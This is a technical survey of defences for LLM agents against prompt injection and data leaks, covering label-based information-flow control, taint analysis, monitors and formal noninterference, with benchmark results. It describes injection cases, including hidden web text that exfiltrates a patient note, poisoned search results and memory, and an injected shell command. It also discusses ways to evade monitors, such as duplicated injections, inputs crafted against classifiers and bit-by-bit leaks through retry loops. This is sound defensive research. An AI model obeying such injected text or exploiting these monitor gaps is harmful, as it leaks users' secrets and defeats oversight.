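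Much more depends on that one approval. If an attacker slips an eleventh task into the email and the user misses it, the agent treats it as trusted and the integrity check won't catch it. Ten separate approvals would be tedious, but the user would see the attacker's action before it ran. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but warn that attackers may try to manipulate what it displays.

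The planner can also proceed without asking the user. When a user wanted a list of appointments and a password-reset link, Prudentia only had to report what it found, so it opened the relevant text without endorsement and finished without interrupting the user.

Prudentia deliberately offers no equivalent for secret data. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues prefer to have the system ask the user about each call. A user may be willing to send a confidential summary to one client without wanting the agent to treat it as public from then on.

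Software could grant some exceptions automatically. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector finds nothing wrong with it, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. If an attacker fooled the detector, the attacker's text would be labeled trusted and would then pass the policy check.

### Recovering from a blocked state

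Without an exception, an agent can get stuck permanently. Suppose its context has label $\ell$, which exceeds the limit $\pi$ that the policy sets for some action. Reading more data can't help, because for any new data with label $\ell_d$,

$$\ell \not\sqsubseteq \pi \;\Rightarrow\; \ell \sqcup \ell_d \not\sqsubseteq \pi.$$

For example, an agent that opens a confidential personnel file just to confirm that it exists can't then send a routine update to the whole company, even if the update contains nothing from the file.

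*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) describes a monitor that responds to a blocked call by listing the permitted ways forward. Sometimes the agent only needs to complete a missed step, such as recording a legal clearance before it emails contract terms. If the recipient isn't cleared to receive the data, a person, a fixed rule or another model can approve that exact call, within limits the deployment sets in advance. Unlike an endorsement in Prudentia, this approval changes no labels, so it doesn't carry over to the next call. A registered program can also produce a safer version of the data, for example by removing personal details.

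Keeping the restrictive data out of the main context from the start is often better. APPA lets the agent create a temporary child branch, which begins with a copy of the conversation and the same label. The child can open the personnel file and return only a confirmation that the file exists. APPA then discards the rest of the branch, and the parent can send its company-wide update. The child has to inherit the parent's label because otherwise the agent could create a branch to escape restrictions on data it had already read.

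To protect the parent, the child can return its answer through a schema that allows true or false, numbers within set limits and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. Kravchenko and colleagues note that hostile input can still affect the answer. If a support agent uses a child to read a public bug report and return its severity, for example, a hostile report could make the child choose the wrong severity. Even a short answer can also leak secret information. Trusting the returned value or letting more people read it requires an explicit decision by whoever deploys APPA. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its actions, such as emails the child has sent.

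APPA closes another gap, in tools that read and send data in one step, by calculating the label a call would produce before running it. Suppose a tool fetches a confidential legal document and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that checks only the context's current label would allow the call, because the context contains nothing secret yet. APPA includes the document's expected label in the check and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

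### How well recovery works

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they designed to exercise these mechanisms. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are much newer than the models in the original FIDES tests. With APPA, the agents completed 88% to 90% of the 200 runs for each model, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. When a permissive policy replaced APPA's restrictions, the agents completed 88% to 93% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 38%.

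The most informative test removed parts of APPA while keeping its policy. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the complete system finished 88.0% of runs. It finished 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the tool that carries out suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in any version. On these tasks, blocking alone was enough for security, and the child branches and remedy tool helped the agent finish more runs.

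The researchers also built two configurations of FIDES for comparison. These completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. These results are weak evidence against FIDES as a design, because the configurations' policies lacked several rules the scenarios required, such as limits on exactly who could receive a document or how often the agent could send it. The researchers had also built the scenarios around APPA's features.

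AgentThreatBench is a somewhat fairer test because other researchers created it. APPA completed 64% to 77% of the benchmark's tasks and allowed no successful attacks in 720 runs. One FIDES configuration allowed 103 successful attacks in 360 runs when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. All 103 involved poisoned memory, because the configuration's policy didn't check what passed from stored memory to the user. A missing rule can leave a route unmediated in any other reference monitor too.

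APPA's protection came with a lower completion rate on those same memory tasks. Under ordinary prompts, it completed 71 of 150, while the FIDES configuration that left the route open completed all 150. Many of APPA's failures came from three tasks in which the agent returned a correct answer in the required format, but the benchmark's scoring program accepted only an exact phrase.

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their main comparison because its standard attacks no longer work on some newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of the injections in 160 workspace runs, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%. If such a model also followed none with labels in place, that would be little evidence that the labels had any effect.

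## Taint analysis: did the model pass the input on?

FIDES and APPA both assume that everything a model has read influenced everything it writes afterwards. This is safe but often false, and when it is false, the agent may be blocked from taking a legitimate action. Taint analysis tries to determine whether data from a source, such as a stranger's email, actually reached a sink, an action where that data would matter, such as a payment. In a conventional program, this can be worked out from the instructions, but when the data passes through a language model, it has to be estimated.

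### Marks that follow bytes

Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, describe a tracker for Android phones. Suppose an app runs three instructions:

```
place   = read_location()
message = "user is at " + place
send(ad_server, message)
```

The tracker marks `place` as location data when the phone returns it. A joined string is marked if either part is marked, so `message` is marked too. Every other operation has a similar rule. At the last line, the tracker detects marked data leaving the phone and reports it. TaintDroid applies these rules in the virtual machine that runs the apps, so it doesn't need the app developers' cooperation. A 2010 study using TaintDroid found that 20 of 30 popular apps potentially misused private information. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by only 32%.

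TaintDroid is a dynamic tracker, which follows one actual run. Static taint analysis examines the code without running it to determine whether any run could carry data from a source to a sink. It covers runs that nobody has tried, but it reports some paths that never occur in practice. If a function's code is missing, static analysis needs a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs affect the function's output.

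Data can also have an effect without anyone copying it:

```
if salary > 100000: band = "high"
else:               band = "low"
```

The word "high" comes from the program's own text, so a tracker that follows only copied data leaves `band` unmarked, even though its value reveals something about the salary. This is called an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copied data. The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which adds a condition's mark to everything the program does because of that condition. *SPA* (2026) applies this to agents that write a plan before acting. Its checker goes through the plan in order and gives each step's output the labels of the step's inputs and of the conditions that led to the step. Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover implicit flows.

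A program-counter label works when the branch appears in the code. A model that reads an email and picks one tool over another also branches, but that branch doesn't appear in the code.

### What a model does to the marks

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, studied how much of an input survives a model call. They took prompts from open-source Python programs, filled in plausible values, ran them, and compared each value with the output. This gave 8,119 pairs, which fall along a scale:

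| What survives | Value in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | "GDP of France" | A sentence containing "GDP of France" |
| The meaning | "fix the login bug" | "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | A 500-word document | A two-sentence summary |
| A single signal | A product review | "4" |
| Nothing visible | "You are a helpful assistant" | No trace of the phrase |

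A tracker that looks for matching bytes would catch the first row and probably miss the rest. The "4" is the hardest case for security because it shares no text with the review but may still decide whether an agent books a hotel. The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. Xu and colleagues examined their own errors and found that some system prompts that leave no visible trace still affect the style of the answer.

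Only 7% of the values left no trace at all. The unused share is probably larger for agents, which would make the conservative rule less accurate for them. A developer who writes a prompt usually includes only what the task needs, but an agent's context also contains leftovers from earlier steps.

Standard static tools, including the widely used CodeQL and Semgrep, miss every flow that passes through a model because they treat its reply as opaque and don't mark it as tainted. Marking every reply as tainted causes false alarms instead. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each consisting of a prompt value and a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, in the same program. Reviewers judged that in 110 pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could reach the operation. Marking every reply found all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms.

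Their own method, PRISM, first has three language models label how each value appears in the output, and drops the values that left no trace. Another model then traces the output through the surrounding code. With GPT-5.5 in that second role, precision (the share of alarms that were real) rose from 31.2% to 72.5%, and recall (the share of real flows found) was 93.6%. Researchers often combine the two as

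$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which rose from 47.5% to 81.7%. However, most of this improvement can't have come from knowing what the model did with its input. Only 26 of the 243 harmless pairs had the label "ignored", and the other labels that justify dropping a value were rarer still. The remaining false alarms disappeared because the second step found that the output never reached the dangerous operation.

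### Label creep

In a static tool, a false alarm wastes a developer's time. In an agent with enforced labels, it can block the user's task, and the error carries over to later steps. Suppose an office agent does several small jobs in one conversation:

| Call | What the result really depends on | Labels under the conservative rule |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar()` | The calendar | None |
| `search_web("venue opening hours")` | A stranger's web page | Untrusted |
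| `read_payroll()` | The payroll file | Untrusted, secret |
| `write_note("Team lunch, Friday, 1 pm")` | The calendar | Untrusted, secret |
| `read_note()`, next day, new conversation | The calendar | Untrusted, secret |

The note contains only a date from the calendar, but it carries both labels because the model had read the web page and the payroll file by the time it wrote the note. If the user asks for a reminder to all staff, the policy blocks it. The next day's conversation begins with no labels and acquires both as soon as the agent opens the note. This accumulation is called label creep. Because nothing in the sequence removes a label, the agent becomes less useful the longer it works.

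Developers might hope to limit the damage by dividing the work among several agents, so that one agent's labels don't affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how far that can go. They used a simulator with no language model in it. Each simulated task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, divided at random among the agents. Certain calls introduced a "high sensitivity" label. An agent that received labelled data, even just to pass it on, kept the label for the rest of the task, and no agent could remove one. The researchers then measured

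$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it}}{\text{all calls}}.$$

The layout of the agents affected the loss. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a star, in which a central orchestrator relays everything, lost about five percentage points more than an ideal layout, in which agents that need each other's results exchange them directly. A hierarchy lost about four points more than the ideal, and a ring about three. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, matched the ideal. Across nine layouts, those with a larger share of the possible links tended to lose less (rank correlation −0.96), because fewer links mean longer routes and every agent on a route picks up the label.

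Adding agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents. But adding agents creates more links to monitor. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Even the ideal layout lost a good deal, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep.

That conclusion more or less follows from the model's assumption that labels only spread, so the comparison between layouts is more informative. But that comparison probably exaggerates the drawbacks of an orchestrator. The simulated hub absorbs the label of everything it forwards, whereas FIDES and multi-CaMeL can forward a value that the planner never reads. The measure also counts calls made under a sensitive label, many of which a real policy would allow. The simulator also treats every dependency between two calls as a real flow of sensitive data. In the lunch example, the unnecessary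 labels came from data that the note didn't use, and no arrangement of agents fixes that within a single conversation.

### Running the model again without the input

If the note didn't need the payroll file, the model should be able to write it without the file. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, turn this into a procedure. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a search returns one trusted page and one untrusted page that both contain the figure. The system runs the model on both pages and gets an answer $y$. It then measures how well the model predicts that same answer from the trusted page alone. With $U$ for the quality of the prediction, $C$ for all the documents and $C_{L'}$ for those that fit a less restrictive label $L'$, the narrower label is a candidate if

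$$U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C_{L'}) \le \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small tolerance. The system then discards the first answer, runs the model again on $C_{L'}$ only, and returns the new answer with the label $L'$.

The second run makes this safe because the text the system returns comes from a model that never received the untrusted page. The measurement may be wrong, or an injection may even have distorted it, but such a mistake makes the answer worse without making its label false. One small flow remains because the untrusted page can still affect whether the system drops it.

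The tests used Llama 2, which is now very old. In one test, the system identified exactly which of 14 documents an answer needed for 86% of questions. Asking the larger Llama 2 model which documents it had used gave the right set for only 13%. On pairs of news articles, the smaller model narrowed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible. In 23% of the cases where it narrowed the label, it dropped an article that the answer needed.

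Extra runs cost money and take time, and their number can grow quickly when there are many labels. They also have to produce a usable result, but an agent rerun without a document may choose a different tool call, and the software then has to select one of the two calls.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Other researchers try to measure influence directly, so that they can keep the first answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with soft ones, which record how much information an output carries about each input. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compute such a quantity.

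GIF selects a span of the prompt and adds a small random shift to the vectors that represent it. The more the model's next-word probabilities change in response, the more information flows from that span to the output. Formally, GIF bounds the mutual information between the shift and the next token, and the researchers proved the bound in Lean. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the agent's recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The researchers use this measurement as a first filter. A small language model then examines the flagged spans and decides whether their influence is acceptable.

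The proof covers only small shifts around the actual prompt, and this turns out to be a serious limitation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, give a simple example. Suppose an input $u$ decides between two output words, and the model chooses the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20u}}.$$

At $u = 1$ the model is almost certain of the first word, and a slight change to $u$ has almost no effect, with a measured influence of about 0.00000004. But at $u = -1$ the model is just as certain of the second word, so the input determines the choice even though a method based on small changes would detect almost no influence. Short, confident decisions are common in practice. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, the alternatives to the chosen words had a combined probability of less than 1%.

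Removing an input altogether avoids this problem, but if the same content appears twice in the prompt, removing either copy alone changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Attention weights, which determine how much each part of the text draws on each earlier part, aren't conclusive either. An input can have a high weight without affecting the output. Xu and colleagues also construct a case where an input's weight is close to zero, but a different value for that input would have reversed the output.

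Their tool, Sightline, still uses attention but doesn't assume that strong attention to an input means the output used it. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures how strongly each attention head (Qwen3-8B has 1,152) attends to each input. A simple classifier, trained on calls that three other language models labelled, then converts these measurements into a score for whether the output used the input.

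Since no such score can be certain, Sightline sets its threshold to control how often it errs. It takes $n$ groups of labelled calls, draws one real flow from each group and sorts the scores. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 999 groups and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is the tenth smallest value. If a new group comes from the same population, a flow drawn from it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

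On calls from programs left out of the classifier's training data, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44% to 66% of false ones, depending on the model. At the same miss rate, GIF removed about 1% of false flows on the three models with a standard design, mainly because the confident decisions forced its threshold almost to zero. With two extra copies of the content in the prompt, Sightline still ranked the real input above an irrelevant one at least 99% of the time. Removing one input at a time ranked them correctly only 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

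In the test relevant to agents, Xu and colleagues examined 120 steps from recorded AgentDojo sessions in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. They set the tolerated miss rate at 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, which is the labels that came from inputs the call hadn't used. The best competing method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%. Averaged over sessions, Sightline missed 3.9% of the real flows. A FIDES-style policy still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

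This is the best evidence so far that labels can be narrowed without giving up much security, but it includes only 34 attack calls, so the true share that gets through could be as high as about 8%. The test also counted labels rather than completed tasks. A call stays blocked if a single untrusted label remains on it, so removing half of the unnecessary labels may unblock far fewer than half of the calls.

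The guarantee holds only on average, over calls that resemble the calibration set, and attackers have an incentive to write text that doesn't. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and nobody in this test tried to write an injection that controls the agent while scoring low on Sightline's classifier. Siddiqui and colleagues' second run would hold up against such an attacker, because it doesn't depend on the measurement being right.

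Sightline is at least practical, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. An open model can stand in for a closed one by reading the same recorded text. The substitute's accuracy stayed within about four points of the original model's accuracy on its own calls.

### Tracing a flow after the fact

All of these methods examine one model call at a time. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to follow data through an agent's whole history, sometimes over several days. Their tool, NeuroTaint, reads the log of a finished session and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sensitive actions.

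Three of the paper's scenarios show what taint analysis has to catch. In the first, hidden text on a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, rewritten "in polished analyst language", so the note's content appears without its original wording. In the second, a poisoned search result says that all findings must be sent to an outside address before any code runs, and the agent calls the upload tool instead of running the code as it normally would. In the third, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast on Monday and uses it in an operations report on Thursday, in a separate session.

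NeuroTaint handles the last case with a record that persists. When the agent saves a note, the tool stores the note's taint labels with it, and when a later session retrieves the note, the labels come back. Each sensitive action then goes through a series of comparisons with every source that could have reached it:

1. NeuroTaint adds a random code to text from a source when it can, and looks for that code in the action's arguments.
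2. It looks for shared wording. An overlap of 15% of the shorter text is enough.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how close they are.
4. It repeats that comparison with short pieces of the source, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the vector of a long page.

If nothing matches, the influence may still be implicit, as with the redirected upload. NeuroTaint then replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model both versions of the history. If the model predicts that the agent would not have made the same call, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

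This test is weaker than it may appear. Siddiqui and colleagues rerun the model and use its output, whereas NeuroTaint prompts a judge to predict what the agent would have done. NeuroTaint also replaces one source at a time, an approach that failed on duplicated content in the Sightline tests. An attacker who plants the same instruction on two pages might therefore escape detection, since the agent would still follow the other copy when one is replaced.

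### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels whether data reached an action, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, tainted data is supposed to reach or influence the sensitive action, and in the other half the source and the action both appear, but the source doesn't affect the action. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, and they ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of a flow.

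NeuroTaint reached an F1 of 0.928, and the baseline 0.522. The breakdown is more useful than the totals:

| Scenario | Does tainted data flow? | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | Yes | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Rewritten over several steps | Yes | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision only | Yes | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | Yes | 30 | 28 | 5 |
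| Other flows | Yes | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| Source and action both present, unconnected | No | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean sessions | No | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Several sources on the same topic | No | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Answer available from general knowledge | No | 6 | 1 | 3 |

On the 140 ordinary controls, checking content as well as paths raised 1 false alarm, compared with 94 for the baseline, which checks only paths. This is the best argument for checking both. The baseline flags an agent that reads a web page and then writes a report, even if the report doesn't use the page.

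But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios with several sources on the same topic. When an action's text resembles an untrusted source but came from elsewhere, a similarity check can't show where it came from. Such cases are common in office work. An agent that summarises six emails about Project X will produce something close in meaning to all six, including any it didn't use. Scenarios with several same-topic sources make up only 7% of the harmless half of TaintBench. If they made up 50% and the error rates stayed the same, NeuroTaint's precision would fall from 92% to about 65%.

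Similarity can also miss leaks. Shim and colleagues note that it works poorly on short or restructured outputs, where the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much one reveals about the other. When Emily got an agent to delete the false entries from a list of medical details, the deletions revealed which details were true but contained no private text to compare.

The baseline's F1 of 0.522 isn't a fair measure of FIDES. The baseline missed 92 of the 200 flows and flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, whereas FIDES as published should miss very few flows from a labelled source within one session, because its rule is conservative. Even a rule that flagged all 400 scenarios would score higher than the baseline, with a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. FIDES is also designed to block actions, not to explain them.

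Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios, decided the labels and built the tool. Two of them reviewed every scenario template before computing any results, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. They also report that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If this means that the harmless scenarios had a stricter threshold, that setting would have suppressed false alarms. It couldn't be used in deployment, where nobody would know in advance which sessions are harmless. On two older benchmarks by other researchers, which label unsafe actions rather than flows, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

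NeuroTaint scored lower with stronger agents. Its recall dropped from 0.935 to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios. This is partly because a scenario designed to produce a flow counts as one even if the agent ignores the attack and nothing flows. The same model was more useful as a reviewer of NeuroTaint's 203 alarms. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, along with 8 of the 187 real ones. But the reviewer also reads the attacker's text, and the test included no attacks aimed at the reviewer.

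NeuroTaint works on completed logs, so it can't stop an email that has already gone out. It can help an investigator find which document caused the problem and which saved notes to delete. An error then wastes some of the investigator's time, so an estimate is much easier to accept than in a system that decides whether a payment goes ahead.

### The ordinary code around the model

One use of taint analysis carries over almost unchanged. The conventional software around every model parses its replies, runs its code, queries databases and opens web addresses. If that software passes the model's output straight to a command shell, anyone who can influence the model may be able to run commands on the machine. Security engineers call this a taint-style vulnerability and have looked for the same flaw in websites for decades.

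A developer deciding whether to execute a model's reply should assume that an attacker could have produced any reply. The analysis can then treat the model's output as a taint source and examine the code that follows, where every operation has a known effect.

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such flaws by running the agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, uses directed greybox fuzzing. It tries many prompts, observes which code each one reaches, and steers the next prompts towards a dangerous operation. The work has led to 23 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for paths from model output to dangerous operations in 75 open-source projects. Developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and had fixed five by publication. These results are stronger evidence than most benchmark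 scores because the flaws were in software that people used, and someone other than the researchers acknowledged them.

PRISM can help when a flaw also depends on what the model does with the input. In one flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, an attacker's message contained a command that prints the system's password file. If the model turned the message into a call to the `exec` tool, the agent ran the command. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether the model will do that. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on this flaw and five others in OpenClaw, and it flagged all six vulnerable versions and none of the six repaired ones. The sample is very small and includes only flaws that the researchers could still reproduce with the models they tried.

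Taint analysis is less useful for coding agents, whose job is to run commands that the model writes. The path from the model to the shell is intentional, so developers learn nothing new from a report of it. The important decision is which commands the agent may run, and a monitor has to make it while the agent is working.

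## What a guarantee means when the model's output is random

The monitor that makes this decision can be ordinary code or another language model, and the choice determines what a developer can guarantee about the monitor. A language model's output is random, so the same request can produce a harmless command one time and a harmful one the next. A guarantee about an agent has to hold whichever command the model produces.

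### Checks around a model and checks by a model

Suppose ordinary code $G$ examines every call and returns "allow" or "deny", and the agent's software runs only the calls that $G$ allows. If $Y$ is the set of all calls the model could output, then

$$\text{for every } y \in Y:\quad y \text{ runs} \;\Rightarrow\; G(y) = \text{allow}.$$

This statement doesn't include a probability. Even if an attacker raises the chance that the model requests a forbidden call from one in a million to near certainty, the call still won't run. The model's randomness affects only how often the monitor blocks the agent and whether the agent finishes its task.

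*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, whose decision procedure was proved correct in Lean. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no call that violated the policy ran. As with Agenra, the proofs don't rule out mistakes in the policy itself, which a language model helped draft and people corrected.

If a model performs the check, or supplies the facts that code then checks, the best anyone can offer is an error rate. *VEPA* (2026) uses a small language model to turn each raw event into a structured record, then applies a deterministic policy to the record. The guarantees apply only after the first step. If the model records an outside recipient as an employee, the policy will reliably give the wrong verdict. A model that chooses the labels for data creates the same problem.

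### Repeated attempts

Consider a judge that misses 5% of attacks, the rate that Sightline's developers tolerated in their test on agents. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is about 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. Twenty emails cost an attacker almost nothing. Reducing the miss rate to 1% helps, but a hundred attempts then succeed 63% of the time.

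Independence means that the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the next, and this can fail in either direction. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one email twenty times amounts to a single attempt, and the chance stays at 5%. But suppose an attacker has twenty versions of an email and the judge always misses exactly one of them. Each version has a 5% chance, yet an attacker who sends all twenty is certain to succeed. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

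$$p \;\le\; P(\text{at least one success}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, np).$$

For ten attempts at 5%, the answer lies anywhere between 5% and 50%.

Even this range assumes the 5% stays fixed. An attacker who learns from refusals can improve each attempt, as attackers did when they could read the explanations from ShadowMem's judge. A defender can limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending a sender after three are blocked.

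Cryptography also relies on probabilities, but its error bounds are much smaller and have a different basis. Someone who guesses a 128-bit authentication tag succeeds with probability 1 in $2^{128}$, so even a trillion guesses have a chance of only about 3 in $10^{27}$. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could forge tags much more often, with a realistic amount of computing power, could also solve a specific problem that they assume to be hard. That assumption may be false, but it is explicit, and the guarantee covers attackers who adapt. A judge's 5% comes from a set of test attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to solve any known hard problem to do better.

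### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

A deterministic check also needs a precise definition of what it should prevent. For secrets, the classic definition is noninterference, under which they can't affect what an observer sees. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two sets of stored data agree on everything public. Then noninterference requires

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(d_1) = \mathrm{Obs}(d_2).$$

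FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues take the steps that an agent actually performed, summarise their effect on the stored data as a function $g$, and require

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

In other words, those steps must have the same public effect whatever the secrets are. The definition therefore does not cover implicit flows, in which a secret determines which steps the agent takes.

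A variation on the Project X task shows what this lets through. Suppose the emails are confidential and the agent runs this program:

```
emails = read_emails(subject="Project X")
late   = quarantined_model("Is the project late?", emails)
if late: send_email(to="supplier@example.com", body="1")
else:    send_email(to="supplier@example.com", body="0")
```

If the project is late, the agent sends "1". That step would send "1" whatever the emails contained, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy, but the supplier still learns that the project is late. The program violates noninterference, because two mailboxes that differ only in their secrets can produce different messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a nearly identical agent, in which an injection picks the branch according to the user's private notes, so the notes leak even though every message passes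 the check on its labels.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. Under that rule, an agent that had opened a confidential mailbox could no longer email anyone outside.

A program that can repeat a one-bit leak can extract much more than one bit. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a revised version of *The LLMbda Calculus*, describes such a leak in CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. An attacker who adapts the program after each attempt could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

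### Noninterference over probability distributions

The FIDES proof treats the language model as a deterministic function, meaning the same context always produces the same output. The check itself doesn't depend on this assumption, since the software examines the labels on whatever call the model outputs. But the theorem has a gap when outputs are random, because an observer can learn from how often something happens.

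Suppose an agent sends a supplier either "1" or "0" in each run. It sends "1" in 60% of runs if the project is late and in 40% if it is on time. Either message is possible in both cases, so a single message can't prove whether the project is late. But a supplier who counts the messages from a hundred runs on the same mailbox will guess correctly about 98% of the time.

Garby and colleagues therefore define security over the whole distribution of results. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with the model has a label. A reply takes the label of the conversation that produced it. Programs can copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can implement a quarantined model in the program instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

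Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the distributions of what an observer sees when the program runs on two inputs that differ only in secrets. For programs that always finish, noninterference requires $\mu_0 = \mu_1$. Some runs never finish, however, and a run that a policy check stops also counts as unfinished. To allow for these, the definition asks only for a third distribution $\omega$ that is at least as large as both everywhere:

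$$\mu_0(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \mu_1(q) \le \omega(q) \ \text{ for every result } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

The supplier example fails this test. The message "1" has a probability of 0.6 in one case, and "0" has the same probability in the other, so $\omega$ would have to total at least 1.2. If 10% of runs didn't finish, and the two messages had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 in one case and 0.4 and 0.5 in the other, $\omega$ could give each message 0.5 and the program would pass. The definition therefore still allows a leak, but it limits the statistical distance between the two distributions to the probability that a run doesn't finish, averaged over the two cases, which is 10% here.

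Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that every program in the language has this property, including programs that get code from the model and then run it. The proof makes no assumption about which outputs are more likely. It covers the interpreter that calls the model, provided the model's replies to a given conversation follow a fixed distribution.

The language also allows endorsement. A second theorem shows that no use of endorsement can expose secrets, but endorsement can still let an attacker's data reach a payment.

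The researchers tested an agent called Randori, written in this language, on AgentDojo's banking suite. Randori first debugs its program on artificial data and only then runs it on the user's account, so errors caused by real data never influence the code. MiMo-v2.5 was the only model they tried in all four of these configurations:

| Agent | Benign utility | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
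| Randori without endorsement | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The utility figures have margins of error of more than 20 points, so only the drop in the last row is large enough to take seriously. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had endorsed the file in advance, so the theorem held even though the money went to the attacker. In about two-thirds of the attack pairs, the attack needed steps that the user's task would never include, so the fixed plan was enough to stop those attacks without the labels.

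### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

Another problem with noninterference is that useful agents reveal private information on purpose. Dongol's example is an assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email determines whether the assistant sends the calendar, and the reply depends on private data, so noninterference rejects the assistant even though it is doing what Alice wants.

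Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let $D(A)$ be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending agent $A$ some input. The real agent is relatively secure if

$$D(\text{real agent}) \subseteq D(\text{reference agent}).$$

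The assistant still counts as secure if an injection makes it send the calendar, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. Sending a password-reset code counts as a leak, because no email would get the code from the reference agent. Nobody has to write a separate policy on what each task may release.

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to settle 25 small cases. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the other six depended on what the attacker could see or do. Several concern approval prompts. If Alice approves use of the email tool, an injection can use up her approval to send private data before her own reply goes out. If she approves the exact message, the attacker can receive only that message. But an attacker who can see when messages arrive may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, because an injected copy arrives one step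 early.

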